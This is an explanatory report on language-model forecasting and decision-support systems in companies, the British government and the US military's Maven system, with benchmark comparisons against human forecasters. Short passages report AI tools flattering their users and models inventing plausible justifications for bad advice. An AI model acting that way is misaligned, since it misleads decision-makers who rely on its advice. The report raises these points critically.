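# Using AI models to recommend operational responses to companies and governments

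## What a system that recommends responses does

Decision-support software gives managers information or advice on an operational problem and leaves the choice to them. It predates modern AI. In 1987, Texas Instruments finished a program that helped United Airlines assign aircraft to gates. Some newer systems estimate how likely an event outside the organisation is, such as a port strike, a flood or an epidemic. They then recommend a response, which may be to move staff, order stock early or raise an alert. Many of these systems now run on large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude), which can search the news and write an argument for a course of action.

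### Five steps from news to action

Take an invented shipping company whose vessels pass through a narrow strait. Two countries on its shores are in dispute, and one has threatened to stop merchant traffic. The company runs a system that watches the situation, and the work goes like this:

1. The system gathers news reports, naval notices, insurance rates and the positions that ships broadcast.
2. It gives a probability. On 1 June the figure is 30%, for the event that merchant traffic through the strait stops for at least seven days in a row, starting before 1 July.
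3. It proposes a response: send the June sailings by the longer route.
4. The operations manager accepts the proposal, changes it or turns it down.
5. Staff carry out her choice. Planners redraw the schedule and captains alter course.

The 30% is a forecast, a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. The longer route is a recommendation, an action proposed on the basis of a forecast and a judgement of costs and losses. The manager makes the decision, and only the decision commits the company to anything.

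Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) similarly divided the work that a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and implementing the action. Their scheme puts the proposal and the choice in one class. For a system that only advises, the two need to be separated because the manager can reject the proposal and do something else. They also pointed out that automation changes what people do and can require them to coordinate in new ways. The shipping company's planners, for example, now have to know which version of the forecast a route change came from.

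The event needs a precise definition so that people can tell afterwards whether it happened. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample question on whether the Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. To count, the rocket has to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. Similarly, a definition of a strait's closure has to settle whether traffic has stopped if a navy escorts a few tankers through. An event that is easy to define may not be quite the one that hurts the company. For example, a five-day closure would not count, but it could still ruin a cargo of fruit.

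### What a forecast leaves out

Suppose a second company sends ships through the same strait and gets the same 30% forecast. It should perhaps keep its route, because it carries furniture, its customers can wait, and the longer route would use up most of its profit. The first company carries parts for a factory that shuts down without them, so it should perhaps reroute. The recommendations differ only because of what the longer route would cost each company, what it would lose if a ship were blocked, and what it puts first when money, contracts and the safety of crews conflict. Karger, Bastani and colleagues, who built a public test of AI forecasting called ForecastBench, call forecasts "essential inputs into informed decision-making".

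Somebody therefore has to supply the costs and priorities before step 3. If the company writes them down, a short calculation gives the probability above which rerouting is worth the cost. If it doesn't, a language model will usually still give advice, but based on guesses about the business that the manager may never see. She may then disagree with the recommendation without knowing whether she disagrees with the 30% or with the assumed price of fuel. If the recommendation lists the probability and the assumptions about the business separately, she can correct either one.

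### Roles, and where decision support ends

A system need not cover all five steps. The company could give it any of the roles below.

| Role | What the system does | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Collects notices and flags changes | Judges the odds, finds the options, chooses |
| Gives a probability | Reports 30% | Finds and weighs the options, chooses |
| Ranks options | Puts waiting, slowing down and rerouting in order | Picks one, or something not on the list |
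| Recommends one | Proposes the longer route | Accepts, changes or refuses |
| Acts unless vetoed | Sends new routes at 18:00 if nobody objects | Has to notice and object in time |
| Acts alone | Sends new routes | Finds out afterwards |

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently doing what a human used to do. All six fit this definition. For example, a clerk once read the naval notices. It is therefore more useful to ask a supplier which step the system takes over, and what happens at that step when it fails, than to ask how automated the system is.

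*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment from before language models, in which thirty people ran a simulated control task with different parts automated and the automation occasionally failed. Performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people recovered worse if the automation had removed them from that part of the task. Performance was also significantly worse when person and system drew up the list of options together than when either did it alone. With so few people and a simulated task, the experiment suggests risks for a workplace such as a shipping office but doesn't measure how large they would be.

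The role given to a language model can also change its advice. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with such models and sorted the working arrangements into 17 patterns. They tested different patterns on real clinical diagnostic cases and found that the choice of pattern can influence both the model's output and the resulting decision. The cases were medical, but the effect probably extends to shipping. A manager who asks for a second opinion on her own plan may well get a different answer from one who asks before she has a plan.

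In decision support, a system informs or advises and a person or body decides. An automated decision takes effect without a person's meaningful judgement on the case. On paper, the line between them falls between "recommends one" and "acts unless vetoed". Under a veto rule, the ships go the long way round if the manager doesn't respond, whether she read the file and agreed or never saw it.

Decisions can be effectively automated even when a person must approve them. If a system sends an employee eighty proposals a day without evidence, and she approves each in a few seconds, she isn't exercising judgement, so the decisions count as automated here whatever the company's handbook calls them. For her approval to be more than nominal, she needs time, the evidence behind each proposal, and the authority to refuse without having to justify a refusal more than an approval. Even then, automation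 bias, the tendency to follow a system's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, can make her approval nominal. The law has its own tests for whether a decision is automated.

### Calibration and the Brier score

People can check whether the system's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which the system gives a 30% chance, about 30% should happen. A single outcome can't show that a forecast was right. If the system gives a 30% chance that a strait will close, that forecast is consistent with the strait either closing or staying open.

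The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one forecast, it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 30% forecast that the strait will close scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it closes and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it stays open. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

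Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting their honest estimate. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who reports 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 50% to look cautious, or 10% to look decisive, raises the expected score to 0.25.

Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. Suppose the company faces ten scares, and three end in a closure. A system that gives a 30% chance of closure every time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but it can't help the company choose which sailings to reroute. Another system gives 60% to five of the scares, including the three that end in closure, and 0% to the other five. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is better, at 0.12, because it distinguishes the more dangerous scares from the rest.

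When an event doesn't happen, the score is almost the same for a 1% forecast as for a 0.1% forecast, although a tenfold difference in the risk of losing a ship matters a lot to a business. The score also gives an error about a minor delay the same weight as an error about a sinking.

### Three kinds of system

Statistical models learn from tables of past cases. A model trained on years of port records, for example, can estimate how late a ship will be. Halawi and colleagues note that this approach works best with plenty of data and conditions that change little. It works poorly when important information does not fit the table. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts property values from comparable sales. If a news report says that the building next door has begun to tilt, anyone can tell that the property's value will fall, but the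 model cannot use the report because its table has no column for it.

Language-model forecasters handle that second kind of material. They research a question, reason about it in words and give a probability, much as human forecasters do when they work from news and experience. Because the probability is for a defined event, people can check it against what happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* distinguishes questions generated from data series from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Language models may have an edge over people on the data questions, which involve looking up many figures and working out base rates (how often such events happen in general). The market questions often call for judgement about novel, one-off events. Whether a particular strait will close in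 a particular June is mostly a question of that kind, so a good record on data questions is weak evidence that a model can forecast it well.

The last option is to ask a language model directly what to do. This system is the easiest to set up, since a manager only has to type "should we reroute?" It is also the hardest to check, because the model leaves any forecast and guessed costs unstated, and an answer like "yes, reroute" can't be given a Brier score. The wording of the question can also change the answer. Chappidi and colleagues cite work in which models leaned towards "no" on moral dilemmas, so the advice depended on whether the question was about acting or holding back, and other work in which changes to pronouns or sentence structure changed the output. A company can make the advice somewhat easier to check by first asking for a dated probability and a list of assumed costs.

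### How a language-model forecaster works

In early 2024, models forecast poorly when simply asked a question. Halawi and colleagues tested 14 models without access to news, and most scored about as badly as answering 50% every time, or worse. To improve on this, they built a pipeline of separate stages. Later systems have kept its outline and improved nearly every part.

The system first breaks the question into sub-questions, because a search for "strait closure" finds only articles about the strait closing. The sub-questions cover related facts, such as whether insurers have raised their rates, how earlier stand-offs ended and when the two governments next meet. Halawi and colleagues turned each sub-question into a search query, had a model rate every article for relevance from its title and first 250 words, discarded the low-rated articles and summarised the rest. In the AIA Forecaster,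 which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, the model runs the search itself and chooses each query based on the previous results. Searching this way lowered the Brier score on ForecastBench questions from 0.123 to 0.114.

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes asking a commercial system from the company FutureSearch whether the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three sub-agents (helper processes with their own research tasks) and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040.

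A single run is unreliable because it may miss a key article or use the wrong base rate, and because language models' outputs vary randomly between runs. The AIA Forecaster therefore makes ten separate forecasts. Averaging them improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140. Using another model to combine all ten into a new answer did worse than the plain average, because that model gave too much weight to the outliers. A supervising model with a narrower job improved the score to 0.1125. It finds where the ten forecasts disagree, runs new searches on those points, and replaces the average only when it has high confidence in the change.

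The last stage is recalibration. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, pulling their probabilities towards 50%, and corrected for this with Platt scaling. The method converts a probability p into log-odds, stretches or shifts them, and converts back:

recalibrated p = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and a and b are constants. When a is √3, as in the AIA Forecaster, and b is zero, probabilities above 50% rise and those below 50% fall. If the shipping company's ten runs average 38%, the manager receives a forecast of 30%.

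That is a big change from a step that adds no new information about the strait, and it could move the figure across the company's threshold for rerouting. The evidence on whether the step helps is mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of competing bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied it to a forecaster built on the newer model GPT-5.1, and the score got 1.7% worse. One possible reason is that a forecaster can err in different directions on different kinds of question. The forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on questions from one prediction market and underconfident on questions from an economic database, so a single correction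 for both would make its forecasts worse on one of them. A company should probably fit the correction to its own kind of question, or leave it out until it has enough outcomes to do so.

Bots also make simple mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one bot that lost 80 points on a single question because of an error in units, and others that thought an open question had already been resolved and answered with near certainty. Some competitors cap their probabilities to limit the damage from any one such mistake.

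A system that answers related questions separately may also contradict itself. The manager may ask for the probability of a closure of at least seven days, and then of at least thirty. The second probability cannot be higher, because every closure that lasts thirty days also lasts seven, but the system may return 30% and then 35%. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and reconcile them, which removed most of the contradictions and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

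*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the forecasting stage. Most systems have a model read all the evidence together and estimate a probability. In LEAP, the model assesses how likely each piece of evidence would be under the possible outcomes, and a fixed formula combines these likelihoods with an explicit starting probability. As a simplified example, suppose one in eight earlier stand-offs over the strait ended in closure, which gives starting odds of 1 to 7. If a report of naval movements is three times as likely when a closure is coming as when it is not, the odds become 3 to 7, or 30%. The factor of three is still a language model's judgement and cannot be looked up. But if the naval report turns out to be false, the manager can remove it, and the forecast returns to 12.5%.

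## How companies, governments and armed forces use these systems

Several start-ups now sell forecasts made by language-model systems. Three of them, Mantic, FutureSearch and Preseen, have talked publicly about their customers but seldom named them. A customer asks about an event and gets a probability, usually with reasons and a list of sources. The customer still has to find the options and choose between them.

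### Forecasts for sale

Mantic, a London company that launched in August 2025, adapts AI models from the large laboratories for forecasting. One of its sample questions, given in UKTN's *AI startup that 'predicts' world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025), is whether Iran will close the Strait of Hormuz, which the invented shipping company could have asked. According to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025), the press release described Mantic as helping business and political leaders with supply-chain disruptions, geopolitical shocks and competitors' moves, though at that point these were only the buyers it hoped for.

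Aaron Rosenberg, an investor who sits on Mantic's board, said that some companies and government agencies had integrated its AI by September 2026, but Mantic declined to name any (CNA, *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for the regulation of its industry and has worked for the British government. The article doesn't report what officials asked or whether the answers changed any policy.

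Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy, according to Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says that some of his customers use its forecasts in trading decisions. Traders need only a probability from the forecaster, because the market gives them a price to compare it with. Suppose a contract on a prediction market, where people bet on events, costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the shipping company's strait closes. A trader who trusts the 30% forecast expects to make 10 cents on each contract, before fees, and buys. The shipping company's manager must estimate for herself what a blocked cargo would cost her, because no market sets a price for it.

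Preseen's other founder, Theo Summer, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again on that scale, because he had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest. His profit is better evidence that these tools work than a press release would be, but the public hears much more about bettors who won than about those who tried the same thing and lost.

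In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes some of what the company's system reads. For a question about Ethiopia, it interpreted election results published in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He thinks accuracy may no longer be the hard part. Decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how their alternatives compare, none of which they can learn from the probability of one event.

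Shevlane says the newest systems can write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. This may help a manager who doesn't know what to ask, but it also means the system determines which risks she hears about.

Customers may also disbelieve a forecast. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. The systems gave 1% and 2.2%. He belongs to a movement that works for such a treaty, and he remained hopeful because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. His reason is fair, but he admits that he rejected the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

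### Alerts, supply chains and summaries

Other commercial systems don't give a probability. In 2010, software from the Boston firm Recorded Future searched web pages for links between people, places and events and arranged them on a timeline. MIT Technology Review's *See the Future with a Search* (2010) describes a search for the drug company Merck that returned recent news on its earnings and the dates on which its drug trials would end. The software collected dates and predictions that other people had published, and readers had to judge them for themselves.

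Supply-chain services do similar work with trade data. The British Department for Business and Trade has hired Altana, whose platform uses AI to provide supply-chain information, for £8 million over three years. IT Brief UK's *UK taps Altana for AI supply chain platform in GBP £8m deal* lists the health department, the Home Office and the body that buys supplies for the National Health Service among those that will have access. The platform's stated purpose is to inform policy. The contract shows that officials will be able to see the data, but it is weaker evidence that they will act on it.

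Man Group, a large hedge-fund firm, told FIA, the futures industry's trade body, that its AI agents sift information about companies it might invest in and reduce it to a few key questions. People stay involved, and the firm says the analysis takes 80% less time. This figure is more credible than a supplier's claim because Man Group does not sell these systems, but it does not show whether the firm chooses better investments.

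### Inside the British government

Eoin Mulgrew leads digital transformation at 10 Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. In *Rewiring the State*, a conference talk, Mulgrew (2026) described several tools his team had built. One lets policy advisers try out a change before ministers decide on it. In his example, an adviser varies the policy on Universal Credit, the main welfare payment for people of working age, and sees the estimated effect on household finances. The tool leaves the choice of policy to people. Mulgrew said many more decisions at Downing Street now draw on modelling, and that the modelling arrives sooner.

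Unlike the forecasts described so far, each of these estimates depends on a policy that the government may never adopt. If ministers drop the policy, nobody finds out whether the estimate was right, so officials can check the simulator only against the results of policies that go ahead or against other models.

A second tool examines the reports that departments send to Downing Street on major projects and manifesto commitments. It assesses both the reports and the people who wrote them, flagging whether a department is habitually optimistic, whether it rates too many of its risks as amber, and whether its past remedies worked. Mulgrew said that his team had built it a couple of weeks earlier and that officials used it every day. Daily use shows demand for the tool, but two weeks is too short to show that its judgements are sound. If the tool marks a department as over-optimistic, officials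 may discount the department's next report even if it is accurate.

An audience member asked whether the policy tool might simply agree with its user. Mulgrew called this a very real risk and gave the example of a user who asks whether to cut income tax to zero and is told that this is absolutely right. His team tries to provoke such flattery before releasing a tool, and coaches the lawyers and policy specialists who will use it. He said the team had seen little of the problem so far, but the only evidence for this is his own account, in a talk he described as a recruitment pitch.

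Extract converts planning documents, including handwriting and hand-drawn maps, into digital form. The government is rolling it out to every local authority in England. The tool supplies information to planning officers but doesn't decide applications. Mulgrew hopes that AI will eventually decide more applications automatically, which would replace the officer's decision.

### From contracts to routine use

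Mulgrew's team has the prime minister's backing, recruits in its own way and pays closer to market rates, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast the rest of the civil service can work. The Cabinet Office doesn't yet have a baseline measure of its "AI readiness" and has commissioned a pilot of 12 to 16 weeks to establish one, according to a contract notice on Stotles, a site that tracks public tenders.

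Use of a system can lag far behind its purchase, as it has in the NHS. In 2023, a consortium led by the American software company Palantir won a seven-year, £330 million contract to help manage patient data. The Week's *Palantir’s growing influence on the British state* reports that the number of NHS organisations using the technology rose from 118 in June 2025 to 151 early in 2026. The target for the end of 2026 was 240. Officials had feared that Palantir's work with the Israeli military and American immigration enforcement would slow the roll-out, and the British Medical Association, which represents doctors, has called for a complete break with the company. The figure of 151 also doesn't show how many people use the platform within each organisation, which could be anywhere from a few analysts to every ward manager.

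Surveys cover more organizations but in less detail. A survey by the research firm IDC, commissioned by SAS, which sells data and AI software, found that government agencies use generative AI at least as much as other industries but invest less than the private sector in making it trustworthy. Using generative AI can also mean drafting letters, so a high rate of use is weak evidence of how many agencies take advice from a system on what to do. In IT-Online's *Government AI predictions for 2026* (2026), a SAS engineer also predicted that agencies would move from pilots to AI agents that increasingly make decisions and carry them out with little human intervention, which would go well beyond decision support. SAS has a commercial interest in that forecast, however, and the forecast includes no measure for checking whether it comes true.

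### Maven and the American military

The US military now uses these systems well beyond pilot projects. Its main one is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), by two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes Maven from direct access to it. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well, but by 2022 it was central to how the corps chose targets. In 2025 a senior official reported 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every combatant command (a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or field) had licences.

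Maven combines several roles that a company might give to separate systems. It gathers sensor reports, images, unit positions and supply data into one store. A system of this type can show an artillery officer likely threats, rank them by priority and suggest which units are best placed to fire. Once a person approves, Maven sends the target information and the order to fire to those units. The shipping company's equivalent would send the captains their new instructions as soon as the manager approved the longer route.

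The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory analysed the system in 2024, so the claim doesn't depend on the supplier's account. It compares staff numbers two decades apart, and sensors and communications also changed in that time. It doesn't compare how often the two teams picked the wrong target, which is what people outside the military would most want to know.

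Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also describe two uses that do not exist yet. In one, Maven would continuously update a draft ammunition order for a commander to review and send. At present, units report their stocks and expected needs for the next 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners check them by hand. The other use would speed up air strike planning, which takes 72 hours because staff have to match each target with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers.

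Missing data is the main obstacle to both. Suppose a target calls for four missiles of a certain type, and a squadron has two free pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. The squadron can fly the mission only if both pilots are qualified to use that missile, and it may record their qualifications only in its own files. Unless somebody enters them into the system, it may propose a mission that the pilots can't fly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's components to open their data for use by AI, but Pentagon leaders have been issuing similar instructions for twenty years.

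CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025) cites reporting that deployed American forces also use newer, chatbot-style tools built on language models for intelligence analysis and decision support. These tools have a wider range of uses than Maven's artillery work, and they will attempt almost any question, including ones nobody has tested them on.

### When such a system suits a task

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a CSET report, gives commanders a way to judge when a decision-support system is fit for a task. It deals with the operational level of war, between single engagements and national strategy, where commanders coordinate units, supplies and artillery. Rerouting a fleet of merchant ships is a decision of roughly the same scale.

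The framework starts with scope, or the situations for which a system has been tested. Models tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. For example, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model that finds flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may miss them in Germany, where the landscape looks different. A broad tool is harder to judge than a narrow one. Some demonstrations have featured a "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units for soldiers, proposes plans and sends commands directly to remotely piloted vehicles. A user of such a tool is likely to use it in situations for which it wasn't tested, without noticing.

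Probasco and colleagues treat predictions as a separate class in their discussion of scope. A missile's path follows physical laws, and engineers can test a model of it. Weather also follows physical laws and is constantly observed, yet forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Human choices are even harder to predict, and some of the uncertainty can't be removed. For example, flipping a fair coin more times gives stronger evidence that the chance of heads is 50%, but doesn't help anyone predict the next flip. Commanders should therefore give extra scrutiny to any system that predicts what an enemy will do.

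Reliable data can also be scarce. Armies struggle to get accurate reports from their own units, and enemies hide or fake information. Social media is a poor guide to a coming uprising because the people who post are not a representative sample and may not do what they write. There may be at most a few hundred past uprisings to learn from. When cases are that scarce, the report rates AI systems below traditional intelligence analysis, in which people draw on a richer understanding of the particular case.

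That last judgement dates from April 2025 and now looks too strong. In September 2026, two AI entrants took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament with questions on politics, economics and culture. Language-model forecasters read about the case at hand, so they are less limited by having few past uprisings to learn from. But few people had a reason to deceive them in the tournament, and an enemy commander has a strong one. They would therefore probably do better at forecasting events in the shipping company's strait, where insurers and port agents publish honest figures, than on a battlefield.

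The third part of the framework covers what the operator and the machine can do as one system. Language models state false things confidently and make up justifications for their advice. These justifications tend to match what the user expects and can lead people to accept bad recommendations. Stress and automation bias also affect judgement. A tool that saves time adds to the pressure by encouraging organisations to cut staff or demand faster decisions. The Navy takes a more cautious approach with its Close-in Weapon System, a gun that defends ships. The gun can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a known procedure.

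The recommendations say that a commander should set when, where and in what circumstances staff may use a system, and be able to withdraw it when conditions change. Operators should train, and those involved in lethal operations should pass examinations. Units should recertify regularly, record errors and appoint an officer responsible for these duties. A company could adopt most of this cheaply. The shipping company, for example, might write a page stating that staff may use the system for advice on closures of the strait but not on piracy, for which nobody has tested it.

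The framework doesn't set a limit on tolerable error or a minimum number of past cases. It is useful because it separates tasks that sellers advertise together. Matching artillery units to known targets does fairly well on scope and data, while predicting a popular uprising does badly on both. Probasco and colleagues found suppliers and officials proposing both tasks as decision support.

### What the label covers

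The uses described so far fill quite different roles.

| Use | What people receive | Role of the system | Source of the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantic, for a US company | Likely changes in regulation | Gives a probability | Seller | In use, customer unnamed |
| Man Group's agents | Key questions about a company | Supplies information | User | In use |
| Downing Street policy simulator | Estimated effects of a policy | Supplies information | Official whose team built it | In use |
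| Altana, for UK departments | Supply-chain data | Supplies information | Contract award | Bought |
| Maven, for artillery | Targets, suggested units, orders | Recommends, then sends orders after approval | Users and outside researchers | In routine use |
| Maven, for ammunition | A draft supply order | Recommends one | Outside researchers | Proposed |

Calling all of these systems decision support has advantages for sellers and buyers, and in the American military the label affects which rules apply. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs fully and semi-autonomous weapons, does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. A commander can therefore adopt a system that recommends targets more quickly, without going through the main policy on lethal autonomy. Rosen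 and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems have attracted little scrutiny because people wrongly presume that they preserve human judgement.

The label also makes a system easier to accept. Mulgrew told his audience that the policy simulator was not necessarily replacing human analysis, a reassuring message for analysts. Suppliers probably also choose the term to limit their liability. If the contract says that the customer decides, the supplier can argue that the customer is responsible when a decision goes badly. This is an inference, since few suppliers would give that as their reason.

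The label is arguably accurate. A probability from Mantic has no effect until somebody acts on it, and the Downing Street simulator does not itself change anyone's benefits. Even Maven sends orders to the artillery only after a person approves them. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds.

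Critics can also point to the speed of these systems as a concern. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, notes that developers advertise automated decision-support systems designed both to analyse battlefield data and to act on it. Even a person who approves each target gives up considerable control if the software chose which targets to show, because she can refuse a bad proposal but can't easily notice a better one that the software left out.

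Both sides can cite the reduction from 2,000 people to 20. If the output is the same, each person now handles a hundred times as much of it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that military staff spend much of their time copying and reconciling spreadsheets and slides. If the 1,980 people removed mostly did that, the remaining 20 could give each target as much thought as before. If some of them were checking whether a building was a barracks or a school, either the software now does that checking or nobody does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list among the risks less cross-checking and pressure to cut the time and people for complex judgements.

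The label fits what is publicly known about the forecasting start-ups and the Downing Street tools. For fast targeting, Cooper's statement establishes who has the authority to decide, but not how much that person actually decides. The military could answer much of that question by publishing how many proposals an officer receives in a shift, how long she spends on each and how many she rejects.

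## Testing the forecasts before and after adoption

Before paying for a forecasting system, a company can look at public contests between AI systems and people, the supplier's own tests, and how the system does on questions about the company's own business. By late 2026, the best AI systems did about as well in the contests as the best human forecasters. But few of the organisers' questions resembled those a shipping company would ask, so a good contest result is a reason to run a trial but doesn't replace one.

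### The ForecastBench parity claim

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several systems were probably now as accurate as the superforecasters. If the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but a test on a small sample may miss a real gap.

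The sample of human forecasts is small and old. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of the benchmark's published data, that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of the questions they answered from prediction markets and forecasting platforms have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, and some answered more than 3,000.

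ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The difference between the two adjusted scores, 0.0047, is much smaller than the width of that interval. The Institute acknowledged that many of the intervals overlap, that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

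The Institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. It doesn't appear to have published any results yet, and a buyer should look for them before relying on the July comparison.

### Objections and replies

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared a week after the announcement. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check. It says the human forecasters in 2024 worked largely alone, although teams consistently do better than individuals, and hardly updated their forecasts. It also says the questions were too easy to look up. The market questions, which the Institute considers the better test of judgement, included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

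Its most serious objection is that a model may simply copy market prices, which is of no use to a customer who can read them for free. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the entries because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price entrants saw. ForecastBench's tests of its own models, with and without the price, don't have this problem. On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

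There are good replies to the copying objection. The Institute published the GPT-4.5 correlation itself, and it keeps a separate leaderboard that excludes models given the market price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right, so copying gave the AI systems no obvious advantage over them. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, because a system that finds the same evidence as the traders should reach a similar number. Dominus accepts the Institute's claim as worded but objects to how others repeat it.

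The objection matters more for a buyer than for the contest. A market may have a price on whether a major strait will close, but probably not on whether dockers will strike at a small port. The drop from 68.1 to 51.5 suggests that a system could do much worse on questions without a market price. The drop would probably be smaller for a commercial system, which can search the news, since the models tested could not.

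Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test of AI forecasts of decisions by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The AI system did about as well as the market, and in explaining one forecast it reported relying heavily on market trackers. The test covered only one institution, whose decisions markets follow unusually closely. Good Judgment says the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the same decisions.

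### Live contests against people

In FutureEval, a contest run by Metaculus, people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season, which avoids comparing bots with an old human baseline. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The professionals could read and comment on each other's forecasts, which addresses the criticism that people were working alone. Metaculus hid these forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots for the bot team by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so that a bot couldn't get in through luck on the shared ones.

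Metaculus then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast and compared the two. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave 50% and the bots 40%, the score is −22.3. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team averaged −1.25 against the professionals in spring, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That average is equivalent to giving the correct answer 49.4% whenever the professionals gave it 50%. A year earlier, the average was −20.03, equivalent to 41% against 50%. In summer, the average was −0.26 (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither season's gap is statistically significant, nor is the change between them. The spring interval is consistent with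 a professional lead of nearly five points.

In July, one of Good Judgment's arguments was that the professionals had won every Metaculus comparison by a large margin. That was true until the spring results came out in September.

A buyer usually gets one system, though, and the team result overstates how well a single system forecasts. In spring the top bot scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten professionals came ahead of every bot in spring, but by summer only four did. Combining forecasts may help the bots more than the professionals, because the professionals had already seen each other's work and their errors were probably more alike. Adding weak systems doesn't help, however. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

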